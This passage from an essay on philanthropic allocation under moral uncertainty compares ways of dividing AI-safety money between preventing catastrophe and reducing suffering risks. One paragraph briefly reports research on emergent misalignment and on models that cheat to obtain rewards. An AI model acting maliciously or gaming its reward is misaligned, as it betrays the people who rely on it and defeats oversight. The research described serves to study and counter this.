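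The disagreement point is a bigger problem for this funder. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would choose whichever one gives the most satisfactory results, so their choice could be called arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that their disagreement point follows from the idea of ownership. But even if the funder accepts that idea, an undesirable project can distort the bargain.

Suppose hybrid work is unavailable, and someone proposes a project that lowers the chance of a suffering catastrophe by 0.21 points, slightly more than mitigation does, but also moves about 1.2 points from the good future to the empty catastrophe. The project is worth 0.21 on the suffering-focused theory, making it the best option on that theory, and −1.00 on the symmetric theory. Without a deal, the suffering-focused representative would spend 30 percent of the budget on it, and the symmetric value of the disagreement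 point would fall from 0.788 to 0.43. The symmetric representative would give up a lot to avoid that, so in the Nash solution prevention's share falls from 70 to 48 percent, and mitigation receives the rest.

Nobody funds the destructive project, but adding it to the list takes 22 percent of the budget away from prevention. This does not violate Nash's axiom about irrelevant alternatives, because that axiom applies only when the disagreement point is fixed. Making doing nothing the disagreement point would avoid the problem, but the funder would have to give up the proportional split. A simpler solution is to exclude, before the bargaining starts, projects that nearly every moral view opposes, such as making human extinction more likely. The funder can do this without favoring either theory.

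Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find a related limit on how well bargaining resists extreme theories. A theory with 1 percent credence can still determine the result if failing to reach a deal would be disastrous on the favored theory but almost harmless on the unlikely one. Under the proportional split, the unlikely theory's representative usually controls only 1 percent of the money, so the danger is small unless that money could do enormous damage.

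### Bargains between real people

Two donors can make the same kind of deal even if neither is unsure about ethics. Ord calls this "moral trade", and Kaczmarek and colleagues cite his argument that people with different moral views should coordinate when both sides would benefit. The disagreement point is also clearer between real people, because it is whatever each would do alone.

Suppose a donor who is certain of the symmetric view has $700,000, and one who is certain of the suffering-focused view has $300,000. If the two sums together have the same effects as the budget in the example, the donors face these outcomes:

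| Symmetric donor funds | Suffering-focused donor funds | Symmetric value | Suffering-focused value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Mitigation | 0.788 | 0.095 |
| Hybrid work | Hybrid work | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Prevention | Hybrid work | 0.998 | 0.086 |
| Hybrid work | Mitigation | 0.69 | 0.179 |

Both prefer the second row to the first, but each would do even better by breaking the agreement while the other kept it. The theory requires imaginary representatives to keep their contracts, but real donors need some reason to trust each other, such as paying into a joint fund or giving in installments that the other can check.

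Gloor recommends that people who are unsure how much weight to give suffering look for projects that do a lot of good on both upside-focused and downside-focused views. He also thinks people should consider other value systems when setting their own priorities, partly so that they can cooperate with those who hold them.

Gloor firmly opposes sabotaging other people's efforts, whatever one's values. People can usually achieve more by their own standards in ways that also benefit others. He points out that even people with the same values could have a motive for sabotage. He imagines two people who agree that creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering. One is optimistic about the future, while the other has become pessimistic after reading some new arguments, and they still disagree after discussing it. If disagreement justified sabotage, they would have to start undermining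 each other's work despite sharing the same ethics, and Gloor thinks no good could come of that.

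## Worldview diversification

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. For years it has divided its giving between rival sets of beliefs about how to do good, an approach it calls worldview diversification. A funder can use this approach without choosing a scale factor or imagining a negotiation, but a fixed split still implies a scale factor, as the worked example will show.

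### Karnofsky's case for spreading the money

Open Philanthropy co-founder Karnofsky (2016) explained the approach in *Worldview Diversification*. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favor a certain kind of giving. These include moral beliefs, factual beliefs, and beliefs about method, such as how far to trust a rough calculation. The approach did not require Open Philanthropy to give its worldviews equal shares, and Karnofsky offered no formula for dividing the money.

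He starts with the case against diversifying. An anti-malaria charity could prevent the loss of a year of life for about $100. Campaigns aimed at egg companies could spare 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life is 25 percent better for two years, a cent buys the equivalent of one hen-year. The campaigns then do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year matters as much as a person's, and none if hens don't matter. The two causes would be about equally good only if the right weight for a hen fell in a narrow range, which seems unlikely. So one worldview is probably a much better guide than the others, and a funder could put all its money behind its best guess. Investors diversify to avoid ruin, but a foundation that achieves nothing faces no extra penalty comparable to bankruptcy.

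Karnofsky rejected that bet for two reasons. He thought any of several worldviews might, with more reflection, turn out to be the best basis for giving, so he tended to see them as roughly similar in expected value. He also expected returns to diminish sharply, and guessed that for causes such as AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good.

Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget achieves 5 units of good on the best one and 1 unit on each of the others. An equal split achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units. Under Karnofsky's guess about diminishing returns, putting the whole budget into the best worldview only doubles its 5 units to 10. MEC would also recommend spreading the money here, because the argument measures all results in the same unit. Returns diminish faster under Karnofsky's guess than in the square-root model, where ten times as much money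 does about 3.2 times as much good. If returns in the worked example always diminished at his rate, prevention's share under MEC with a scale factor of 1 would be 87 percent instead of 93 percent. Karnofsky acknowledges that the argument fails if one worldview offers opportunities that are orders of magnitude better.

His second argument applies to worldviews whose values can't be measured in a common unit. He imagines people with different values making an agreement before they know how much money each will have. They might agree that anyone who ends up far richer than the rest will fund everyone's most important causes until returns diminish. The rich person would then achieve about half as much by their own standards, while everyone else would gain a great deal.

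The worked example has the same pattern under square-root returns. Suppose two people, one supporting each theory, are equally likely to end up with the whole budget. If the winner spends it as they like, the expected value is about 0.75 on the symmetric theory and 0.15 on the suffering-focused one. An agreement to split the money evenly raises these to about 0.88 and 0.18. With constant returns, the agreement doesn't raise the expected value on either theory. The shares are equal only because the two people have equal chances of getting the money. A funder who wants shares that match their credences needs a further argument, such as one based on the idea of ownership behind Moral Marketplace Theory.

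Karnofsky's third argument is about option value, the benefit of being able to change course later. Hiring specialists and learning a field takes years, so a funder already working in several causes can expand quickly in one of them if its views change. It can also advise donors whose best guesses differ from its own. For the funder in the example, this is a good reason to employ someone who understands mitigation. But a small program could provide most of that benefit, so the argument does little to support a 30 percent share.

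### Separate buckets of capital

By 2018, Open Philanthropy planned to divide its capital into "buckets", each of which would follow one worldview. It had encountered the two-envelopes problem, in which the best allocation depends on which unit of value is held fixed. If the unit is the value of a human life, someone with 10 percent credence that chickens matter at least 1 percent as much as humans would spend heavily on chickens. But if the unit is the value of a chicken's life, even 10 percent credence that only humans matter would lead them to send nearly everything to human causes.

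Each bucket would have its own test for when to make a grant and when to save the money. Open Philanthropy expected at least half of its capital to go to buckets focused on the long-term future. It also expected to put about 10 percent into straightforward help for people in need, partly because the board would have been uncomfortable giving only to speculative causes. The planned shares therefore reflected practical aims as well as the credibility of each worldview.

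Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes the current practice, which uses four worldviews:

- Global health and wellbeing, which generally favors measurable gains, often for very poor people.
- Global catastrophic risk, which focuses on unlikely events that could cause extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential.
- Scientific and technological progress, which emphasizes improvements that build on one another.
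- An animal-inclusive worldview, which extends moral concern beyond humans.

In 2016, Karnofsky listed expected value first among the reasons to diversify, but he doubted how much sense it made to compare worldviews in those terms, because they might have no common scale. Coefficient Giving now considers the lack of a common scale the most compelling reason to diversify, though it accepts that this is controversial. It generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, without a precise formula, and accepts that this won't maximize impact by any single standard. It also thinks smaller donors, and donors with more conviction, can reasonably focus on one area.

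This justification is weaker for the funder in the worked example. Coefficient Giving contrasts a worldview built on reciprocity and social bonds with one that adds up welfare across all sentient beings, and the two disagree about what kinds of things matter. The symmetric and suffering-focused theories disagree only about how much weight to give happiness and suffering, so it is easier to imagine roughly comparing them.

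### When a worldview includes a forecast

A worldview, unlike a moral theory, might include a forecast of how likely s-risks are. Suppose the funder's two worldviews belong to two groups of people. One group holds the symmetric theory and thinks 1 in 200 AI catastrophes would involve vast suffering. The other holds the suffering-focused theory and thinks 1 in 3 would. Based on their own forecasts, the first group values prevention at 0.995 and mitigation at 0.02, while the second values prevention at 0.33 and mitigation at 1.33.

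Much of this apparent moral conflict is a disagreement about facts. If the first group accepted the second group's forecast, it would value prevention and mitigation almost equally, at 1.32 and 1.33. The second group would still prefer mitigation under the first group's forecast, but by only 0.015.

Keeping each forecast tied to a moral view can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the funder gives the optimistic forecast a probability of 70 percent and the pessimistic one 30 percent. Mitigation is worth about 0.41 on either theory, compared with 1.09 for prevention on the symmetric theory. A program officer who manages the symmetric theory's budget using the optimistic forecast will value mitigation at a fiftieth of prevention, although it is worth more than a third as much on the funder's forecast. The officer will therefore offer too little in any trade that involves mitigation. Under square-root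 returns, a budget based on the symmetric theory alone would allocate almost nothing to mitigation on the optimistic forecast and about 12 percent on the funder's.

A moral view doesn't commit its holder to a particular forecast. DiGiovanni, for example, argues that s-risk reduction deserves high priority, yet thinks the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. The funder can therefore use the same forecasts for both budgets and let only the moral weights differ. New evidence about AI then changes what each budget buys, and new moral arguments change the budget's size.

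The two kinds of belief are harder to separate when people disagree about method. Some people doubt s-risk work because they distrust any chain of speculative reasoning about digital minds, whatever probability it produces. Averaging their forecast with others would rely on the method they reject. A separate budget accommodates their doubt better, although many of them would distrust much of the work on preventing AI catastrophe for the same reason.

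### The exchange rate implied by a 70–30 budget

Suppose the funder adopts fixed shares equal to the credences, giving 70 percent of each year's money to prevention and 30 percent to mitigation. The funder can do this without deciding how bad a unit of suffering is on one theory compared with the other. But anyone who knows what each project achieves can work out which scale factor between the theories would justify the split.

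With a scale factor of *s*, spending the whole budget on prevention has a weighted value of 0.728 + 0.015*s*, and mitigation has a weighted value of 0.14 + 0.06*s*. Under square-root returns, MEC chooses 70–30 when the first is √(0.7/0.3) ≈ 1.53 times the second:

0.728 + 0.015*s* = 1.53 × (0.14 + 0.06*s*), so *s* ≈ 6.7.

The funder therefore acts like someone who maximizes expected choiceworthiness with a factor of 6.7, which is within the plausible range and not far from the factor of about 5 that normalization gives.

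Now suppose researchers find a way to make mitigation twice as effective, so that spending the whole budget on it is worth 0.40 under both theories.

| Effectiveness of mitigation | Factor implied by a fixed 70–30 split | Prevention's share under MEC if the factor stays at 6.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the original | 20 | 90% |
| Original | 6.7 | 70% |
| Twice the original | 1.8 | 37% |

If the funder discovers that mitigation is twice as effective, the implied factor falls from 6.7 to 1.8, even though the funder's ethical views have not changed. Someone who kept the old factor would move about a third of the budget into mitigation.

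Sempere argues in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that fixed yearly budgets for each cause can imply inconsistent exchange rates between causes from year to year. He infers these rates from the grants a funder makes and rejects. If a funder's last grant in one area is the same size as a grant it rejects in another, it has acted as if the first were better. In his example, two such comparisons imply that the funder values a unit of good in one area at between 0.2 and 0.6 units in the other. With different proposals the next year, the same budgets can imply a range that doesn't overlap with the first.

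A funder who thinks the theories have no common scale might not care about this, because they never meant the split to express an exchange rate and need not defend one that someone else calculates from it. But Sempere also argues that fixed budgets miss changes that would achieve more in both areas, which is a problem whether or not the theories share a scale.

Suppose mitigation is as effective as originally assumed in the first year and twice as effective in the second. The funder has the same budget each year, and the table shows each year's spending as percentages of that budget.

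| Plan | Year 1: prevention / mitigation | Year 2: prevention / mitigation | Symmetric total | Suffering-focused total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 70 / 30 | 70 / 30 | 2.07 | 0.412 |
| The budgets trade | 80 / 20 | 61 / 39 | 2.08 | 0.423 |
| The mitigation budget saves | 70 / 12 | 70 / 48 | 2.09 | 0.430 |

In the second plan, the mitigation team gives up money in the first year and gets most of it back in the second, when its spending is more effective. The gains are small, but both outcomes improve by their own theory's measure, so no exchange rate between the theories is needed. The third plan does better without any trade, because the mitigation team saves some of its own money for the second year. Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan allowed for this, with the timing of saving decided separately for each bucket. Both improvements require someone to foresee in the first year that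 mitigation will become more effective. Sempere accepts that such gains would not be easy to find.

### Trade between the budgets

The obvious remedy is to let the people who run the budgets trade with each other. Sempere suggests that they might even agree on a fixed exchange rate in advance. But he objects that a negotiated rate would be "dangling", because it would depend on arbitrary things such as each side's starting position, bargaining skill and stubbornness. He suspects that funders would often do better to work out how much they value results in each area and then maximize the total value.

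Under a formal rule such as the Nash solution, the bargain doesn't depend on skill or stubbornness, because the negotiators are imaginary. It still depends on the starting position, which is what happens without a deal. A proposal can change that position, and therefore the bargain, even if nobody funds it, as the destructive project in the previous section showed.

Sempere's alternative, in which funders ask directly how much they value each result, also has a problem. They have to choose a scale factor, and there are good arguments for both ends of the range from 1 to 100. His advice to invest in better estimates is sound where the missing information is factual. He thought estimation was fairly advanced in global health but very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future, which includes both prevention and mitigation. But even a good estimate of how much suffering a project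 prevents wouldn't show how much that matters on one theory compared with the other.

It seems best to combine the two approaches. The funder can allow any trade between the budgets that is better on both theories, which requires no view about the exchange rate. They can also calculate the implied factor each year as a check on the split. Almost no one who holds these theories could defend a fixed split that implied a factor of 0.5 or 500.

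Open Philanthropy's other way to soften fixed priorities was to accept a modest loss on one worldview for an unusually large gain on another. Suppose work for hens does as much good per dollar as improving five years of human life, while ordinary health charities improve one year for every $500. Now suppose a treatment for a rare disease would improve two million years of life for $1 million, or two per dollar. The treatment is 1,000 times as good as ordinary health spending but less than half as good as the work for hens. A funder who compared everything on a single scale would refuse it, which many people think would be a mistake. Sempere calls the principle of accepting such trades inelegant and would rather use consistent relative values. The example is persuasive mainly to people who doubt the weight given to hens, and they already distrust the single scale.

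### Which worldviews get a budget

A funder has to decide how to draw the boundaries between worldviews, and this can matter as much as the credences assigned to them. Splitting the money between symmetric and suffering-focused theories divides it by how much suffering counts. The funder could instead have one budget for directly reducing suffering, one for reliably increasing what humanity can do (for example, by improving health), and one for long shots with enormous potential effects. Supporters of such a scheme can argue that its boundaries follow questions on which reasonable people are torn, such as how far to trust speculative calculations. They find it much less reasonable to be torn over whether only humans matter.

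Prevention and mitigation would probably both be funded from the budget for long shots, so they would compete for the same money. Mitigation might get nothing from it, while the budget for reducing suffering went to helping farm animals. This could happen even if the funder had 30 percent credence that suffering counts 100 times as much as happiness.

Coefficient Giving's four worldviews have a similar effect, because both kinds of work fit most naturally under global catastrophic risk and none of the four is defined by giving suffering extra weight. In 2018, Open Philanthropy considered devoting all its long-term work to preventing a vast future full of suffering, but judged this a much narrower target than reducing the chance of extinction. This judgment is about what grants can achieve, so it could change as researchers propose better mitigation projects.

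A separate suffering-focused budget would guarantee mitigation some money, but the same argument could support a budget for every moral view with a few supporters. A funder could reasonably give a view its own budget only if the view would change how the funder spends a significant sum and remains plausible after the funder has looked at the arguments against it. The suffering-focused theory easily meets the first condition in the worked example. Whether it meets the second depends on the arguments about the asymmetry discussed earlier.

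### Splitting to avoid large mistakes

Some people favor diversification because they don't trust themselves to calculate expected value correctly. If they gave the whole budget to the cause with the highest estimated value, a mistake in the calculation could misdirect all of it. Dividing the budget among worldviews limits the loss from funding one that didn't deserve it to that worldview's share.

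The minimax regret rule is one way to make this precise. Regret is the difference between what the funder achieved and what they could have achieved had they known the truth. The rule selects the split whose largest possible regret is smallest. With constant returns and a share *x* for prevention, the regret is 0.84(1 − *x*) if the symmetric theory is correct and 0.15*sx* if the suffering-focused theory is. The largest regret is smallest when the two are equal:

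*x* = 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.15*s*).

Prevention gets about 85 percent with a scale factor of 1, 46 percent with a factor of 6.7 and 5 percent with a factor of 100. So the rule can justify a split even with constant returns. But it still needs a scale factor, and it doesn't use the credences, so a theory with 1 percent credence would affect the split as much as one with 99 percent.

A simulation compared this rule with two others for a donor who divides money between two causes without knowing how much good a dollar does in either. The donor is risk-averse, meaning that each extra unit of good adds less to the donor's satisfaction than the one before. For each case, the simulation measured how far each rule's split was from the donor's ideal split. The Bayesian rule, which gives everything to the cause with the higher expected value, was most often the closest, but when it was wrong, it was further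 off than the others. Minimax had a smaller average squared error, and dividing the money in proportion to the best guess of each cause's value had the smallest.

This gives limited support to a 70–30 split. The winning rule divides money in proportion to estimated value, not credence. With a scale factor of 1, the values are 0.743 for prevention and 0.20 for s-risk reduction, so prevention would get 79 percent. With a factor of 6.7, it would get about 60 percent. Distance from the ideal split is also a poor measure of harm. When two causes are about equally good, giving everything to the wrong one is far from the ideal split but loses very little value.

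The result also depends on the donor's aversion to risk, which is hard to justify in charitable giving. Suppose a donor can choose between a 60 percent chance of helping both of two people and helping one of them for certain, chosen by a coin toss. A sufficiently risk-averse donor prefers the second option. But each person would have a 60 percent chance of being helped under the first option and only 50 percent under the second, so both would want the donor to take the risk.

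### One donor's budget or the whole field's

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the AI safety field spends 97 units of money on prevention and 3 on mitigation. A donor with 10 units has 70 percent credence in the symmetric theory and 30 percent in the suffering-focused theory, and she wants a split proportional to those credences. She could apply that split to her own giving or to the field's total spending.

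| Her rule | She gives prevention | She gives mitigation | Field's new total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own budget should be 70–30 | 7 | 3 | 104 and 6 |
| The field should be as close as possible to 70–30 | 0 | 10 | 97 and 13 |
| MEC, factor of 1, square-root returns across the field | 5.6 | 4.4 | 102.6 and 7.4 |

A 70–30 split of the field's 110 units would put 33 into mitigation, 30 more than it had. She can supply only 10 of these, so all of her money goes there. Under the third rule, she applies the worked example's values to the whole field and wants 93 percent of its money to go to prevention. Prevention already has 97 percent, so mitigation gets almost half of her donation, even though she uses the scale factor most favorable to prevention.

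The rule she should follow depends on why she wants to split her money. If she thinks each theory is entitled to a share, the rule applies to her own budget and other people's spending doesn't matter. If she wants to split because returns diminish, she has to consider spending across the whole field, because the next dollar's effect depends on what everyone has already funded. Similarly, Karnofsky suggests that the terms of his imagined agreement might direct rich people toward neglected causes, where their money can change more.

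Aiming for a target for the whole field has its own problems. Other donors chose the 97–3 split, perhaps for good reasons, and she would be correcting it using only her own moral credences. Other donors may also respond to her giving. If a large foundation would have given mitigation 5 units next year and sees that she has filled the gap, it may give that money to prevention instead. Her 10 units would then have added only 5 to mitigation. And if many donors try to fill the same gap without telling each other, mitigation may receive far more than any of them intended.

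She also needs to check that mitigation can use the money, since ten units would more than quadruple the field's funding. The square-root model assumes that good projects exist at every level of spending, which may be false for a field with fewer than 50 people. The donor can use the whole field to estimate returns without taking responsibility for its overall balance. She can estimate what the next dollar would achieve in each area, given what others will probably fund, and apply her preferred rule for moral uncertainty to those estimates.

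### Current spending on AI safety and s-risks

Funding for AI safety is growing quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million for technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, updated in November 2026, gives rough figures for the main funders, including these:

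| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | $1.2 million | $4 million |

Manifund's figures, including smaller funders, total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, though some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than Coefficient Giving's own figure because Manifund includes a more general fund for catastrophic risks.

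Spending on s-risks is much harder to estimate, because funders do not usually report it separately. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, is the funder whose priorities are closest to reducing s-risks. According to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, it works on conflict involving AI, misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and the welfare of AI systems. It has funded the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works mainly on s-risks, and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Some of its grants go to other causes, such as animal welfare, but even if all $30 million had gone to reducing s-risks in 2025, that would have been only about 5 percent of the total.

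Other large funders have supported s-risk work. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* lists Macroscopic, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its institutional donors. But no large funder appears to treat suffering-focused ethics as a worldview with its own share of funding. Macroscopic comes closest in practice, yet Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* describes the funder's goal as a future "guided by reason and compassion", which people with either moral view could support.

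Small donors have also lost two general funds. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million since 2017, closed in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the fund's managers wanted to do other work and that many other funders had entered the field. Some of the grants the managers found most exciting, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, had also caused legal difficulties for the fund's parent organization. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and other long-term projects, and $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund.

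The old fund could support almost any work on the long-term future, though in recent years it mostly funded AI safety. EA Funds says the successor fund focuses mainly on technical AI safety and AI governance. It is open to funding work on digital sentience but expects this to be a small minority of grants, and it does not mention s-risks by name. A donor who wants to fund s-risk reduction now has more reason to choose the recipient directly.

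Some research serves both prevention and mitigation, so counting only the work labeled as mitigation can understate how much is being done. The Center on Long-Term Risk helped discover "emergent misalignment", in which a language model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior starts to act maliciously in general. The center studies this because a malicious AI could be especially likely to cause suffering. It also led work on "inoculation prompting", a simple technique for steering what a model learns from such training, and researchers at Anthropic found that the technique helps against models that cheat to get a reward. A prevention budget could easily pay for much of this work.

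The Center's finances also suggest that the field can absorb only a little money at once. At the end of 2025, it was seeking $400,000 to meet its target budget for 2026, which included hiring one to three empirical researchers, one conceptual researcher and a community coordinator. Its research director had left in August, and it had cut back its community work after losing staff. A funder with $10 million and a fixed 30 percent for mitigation would have had $3 million to spend on it, more than seven times what the Center sought. Unless other good projects were ready, the funder would have had to save some of that money, use it to start new organizations, or split the cost of hybrid work between the mitigation and prevention budgets.

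## Testing a split and revising it

Before committing money, the funder should check how much the split depends on the choice of rule and on inputs that nobody knows well. The table gives the results for the worked example, assuming 30 percent credence in the suffering-focused theory and constant returns. Giving both theories the same range produces a scale factor of roughly 5.

| Rule | Scale factor | Prevention and mitigation only | Hybrid work also available |
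|---|---|---|---|
| MEC | 1 | All prevention | All prevention |
| MEC | 5 | All prevention | All hybrid |
| MEC | 100 | All mitigation | All mitigation |
| Moral parliament | Any | 70% prevention, 30% mitigation | All hybrid |
| Worldview diversification | Any | 70% prevention, 30% mitigation | 70% prevention, 30% mitigation |

The parliament row uses the Nash solution with an unweighted product, taking the proportional split as the disagreement point. If hybrid work were unavailable and delegates could vote only for whole projects, they would put everything into prevention. The last row assumes no trade between the two budgets. Such a trade could include an agreement to fund hybrid work.

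The next table shows how far each use of the budget falls short of the best available option if a given scale factor is correct. Each figure is the percentage shortfall in expected choiceworthiness.

| Use of the budget | Factor 1 | Factor 5 | Factor 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prevention | 0% | 9% | 64% |
| All mitigation | 73% | 50% | 0% |
| 70% prevention, 30% mitigation | 22% | 22% | 45% |
| All hybrid | 8% | 0% | 7% |

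Hybrid work loses at most about 8 percent at any factor between 1 and 100. These percentages mean little to someone who thinks the theories have no common scale, but that person still has a reason to prefer hybrid work to the 70–30 split, because it is better on both theories.

But that advantage depends on invented numbers. If hybrid projects were more than about 12 percent less effective than the example assumes, the symmetric theory would favor the 70–30 split over spending everything on them.

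### Changing one input at a time

A simple test has four steps:

1. Write down the current recommendation and every input behind it.
2. Move one input to the lowest value the funder could defend, then to the highest, and leave the others alone.
3. Recalculate under each rule. Record whether the recommendation changes and how much the funder would lose by sticking with the old one.
4. Repeat the test with groups of inputs that would probably be wrong together, such as several forecasts from the same pessimistic expert.

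The table applies this test to the example with all three projects available. In the fourth row, mitigation has a 50 percent chance of achieving nothing. In the fifth, prevention slightly raises the chance of a suffering catastrophe, so it is worth 0.94 on the symmetric theory and −0.05 on the suffering-focused one.

| Change | MEC, factor 1 | MEC, factor 5 | MEC, factor 100 | Parliament, any factor |
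|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Prevention | Hybrid | Mitigation | All hybrid |
| Suffering-focused credence is 10% | Prevention | Prevention | Hybrid | 36% hybrid, 64% prevention |
| Suffering-focused credence is 60% | Hybrid | Hybrid | Mitigation | All hybrid |
| Mitigation may achieve nothing | Prevention | Hybrid | Hybrid | 30% hybrid, 70% prevention |
| Prevention is harmful on the suffering-focused theory | Hybrid | Hybrid | Mitigation | All hybrid |
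| Hybrid work achieves a fifth less | Prevention | Prevention | Mitigation | 66% hybrid, 34% prevention |

Every change alters at least one recommendation. The scale factor matters most for MEC, because raising it from 1 to 100 changes the recommended project in every row.

Some of these changes hardly matter. With a factor of 1, a funder who stayed with prevention after learning that it was harmful on the suffering-focused theory would get 0.643 instead of 0.681 from hybrid work, a loss of about 6 percent. With a factor of 100, a funder who stayed with mitigation after learning that it might achieve nothing would get 3.07 instead of 5.73, a loss of about 46 percent. A funder who believes in a high scale factor should therefore put more effort into finding out whether mitigation works.

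In the parliament, hybrid work's share oddly drops from 100 percent to 30 percent once the chance that mitigation works falls below 85 percent. When mitigation is certain to work, the suffering-focused representative would fund it without a deal, so the symmetric representative gives up prevention in exchange for moving that money to hybrid work. Below 85 percent, the suffering-focused representative would fund hybrid work anyway, and the symmetric representative has nothing to gain by giving up prevention. A jump like this is a reason to re-examine the disagreement point before acting on the result.

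### Common mistakes and how to find them

The funder can multiply all the suffering-focused values by 10 to see whether the recommendation depends on an unexamined scale. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Harry is deciding whether to eat chicken and is unsure whether human welfare matters 10,000 times as much as animal welfare or the two matter equally. If the equal view raises the value of animal welfare, their numbers imply that he should avoid chicken once his credence in that view passes about 1 percent. If it lowers the value of human welfare instead, the threshold is about 99 percent. At any credence between those thresholds, the answer depends on the scale, so an argument based on Harry's credences needs to include it.

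A theory's share of the budget may achieve little that the theory values. The funder can check by comparing the share's value on that theory with the value of spending the same money elsewhere. If mitigation had only a 10 percent chance of working, giving it 30 percent of the budget would be worth 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 on the suffering-focused theory, while adding that money to prevention would be worth 0.015. The mitigation budget would then be a symbolic concession to people who worry about suffering, since prevention would do more to reduce it.

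A funder who values every project on every theory can see when one budget works against another, because some of the values will be negative. In the most pessimistic variant of the example, where prevention is worth −0.10 on the suffering-focused theory, a 70–30 split does slightly more harm than good on that theory. Two program officers who each report only on their own theory would not notice this.

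Pessimism that the funder has counted twice, once as a forecast and once as a moral credence, is harder to spot. The funder can test for it by asking how they would react to learning that the future will be much happier than expected. If their credence in suffering-focused ethics would fall, some of it was really a forecast. Even a small overlap can change which option wins. In the same pessimistic variant, with a factor of 5 and no hybrid work, prevention beats mitigation by 0.47 to 0.44. If the pessimistic forecast also raised the funder's suffering-focused credence from 30 to 35 percent, mitigation would win by 0.48 to 0.40.

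Repeating these checks each year would also reveal the shifting exchange rates that Sempere objects to in fixed budgets.

### Software that runs several rules

In 2024, the research organization Rethink Priorities released the *Moral Parliament Tool*, which applies different rules to the same list of charitable projects. Users fill a parliament with worldviews in proportion to their credence in each. Each worldview has settings for which creatures matter, whether future individuals count, what makes a life go well, how much risk to accept, and whether preventing bad things matters more than creating good ones. The 19 hypothetical projects have settings for whom they benefit, how large their effects would be, and how likely they are to fail or backfire. The tool uses these settings to score every project on every worldview, then applies the rule the user selects.

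The team tried to model the effective altruism community using a 2019 survey, in which about two-thirds of respondents identified as utilitarians and a quarter of those leaned toward negative utilitarianism. The team therefore gave about one in six seats in the parliament to a view on which preventing suffering has value but creating pleasure does not. The parliament divided money among nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks.

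| Rule | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Catastrophic risks |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Several causes, with little for standard global health projects |
| Proportional shares or Nash bargaining | The widest spread of projects |

These results assume diminishing returns, but Rethink Priorities found the same general pattern without them. The rules also differed in their response to new facts. When the team assumed that a campaign for laws against existential threats had ten times the effect, the campaign became favored under MEC and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting. With a large enough increase in its assumed effects, even an arts charity came first on every worldview except negative utilitarianism.

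The exercise included a suffering-focused theory, but none of the nine projects aimed specifically at reducing s-risks. It shows that the choice of rule can matter a great deal, but not how the delegates would divide money between prevention and mitigation. A user could add both as custom projects. A useful first run could follow *Navigating Bioethical Disagreements*, a later version of the tool for public health, in which Rethink Priorities gave all the projects effects of about the same size so that differences in the results would come mainly from values.

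In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, Davis (2025), the organization's chief executive, uses the software to argue against confidence in any one cause. Davis reports that, with the same credences and factual assumptions, the choice of rule could send at least 75 percent of the money to global health, to animal welfare or to catastrophic risks. Adding a tenth project, on the worst methods of pest control, substantially changed the result under the Borda rule, which scores each option by how many others it beats. It changed the result only slightly under the other rules.

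Rules sometimes agree more closely than this. *Normative Uncertainty and Wild-Animal Suffering* (van Capelleveen, 2018) applied My Favourite Theory and several versions of MEC to a choice between helping wild animals, fighting climate change, improving factory farms and relieving poverty. A refined version of My Favourite Theory and all the versions of MEC recommended helping wild animals under nearly the same conditions. The four moral theories it used differed only in whose well-being counts, so none gave suffering extra weight.

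In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which uses a newer model to divide real donations among charitable funds. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the model applies six rules, gives each rule its own credence, and averages the resulting allocations. It assigns the money in steps of $2 million and lowers its estimate of a fund's effectiveness as that fund receives more.

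Rethink Priorities' model would be a poor guide to reducing s-risks in its current form, because it scores funds that work on catastrophic risks only by the expected years of life they save, though Rethink Priorities may add other measures. A grant that prevented vast suffering without saving any lives would score zero, however much credence the user gave to suffering-focused views.

A single input can also dominate the newer model's results. Rethink Priorities told a reader that giving any weight meaningfully above zero to effects more than 500 years away can greatly raise the scores of projects that prevent extinction. Some of the fund's 14 worldviews ignore these effects, which limits this input's influence on the final allocation. The team was preparing a fuller sensitivity analysis.

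### Whether to study ethics first

A funder who is unsure which moral theory is true could spend some of the budget trying to find out. The most this could be worth is the gain from learning the answer for free and with certainty. The funder would then choose prevention if the symmetric theory is true and mitigation if the suffering-focused one is. If these are the only projects and the scale factor is 1, the expected value rises from 0.743 to

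0.7 × 1.04 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.788,

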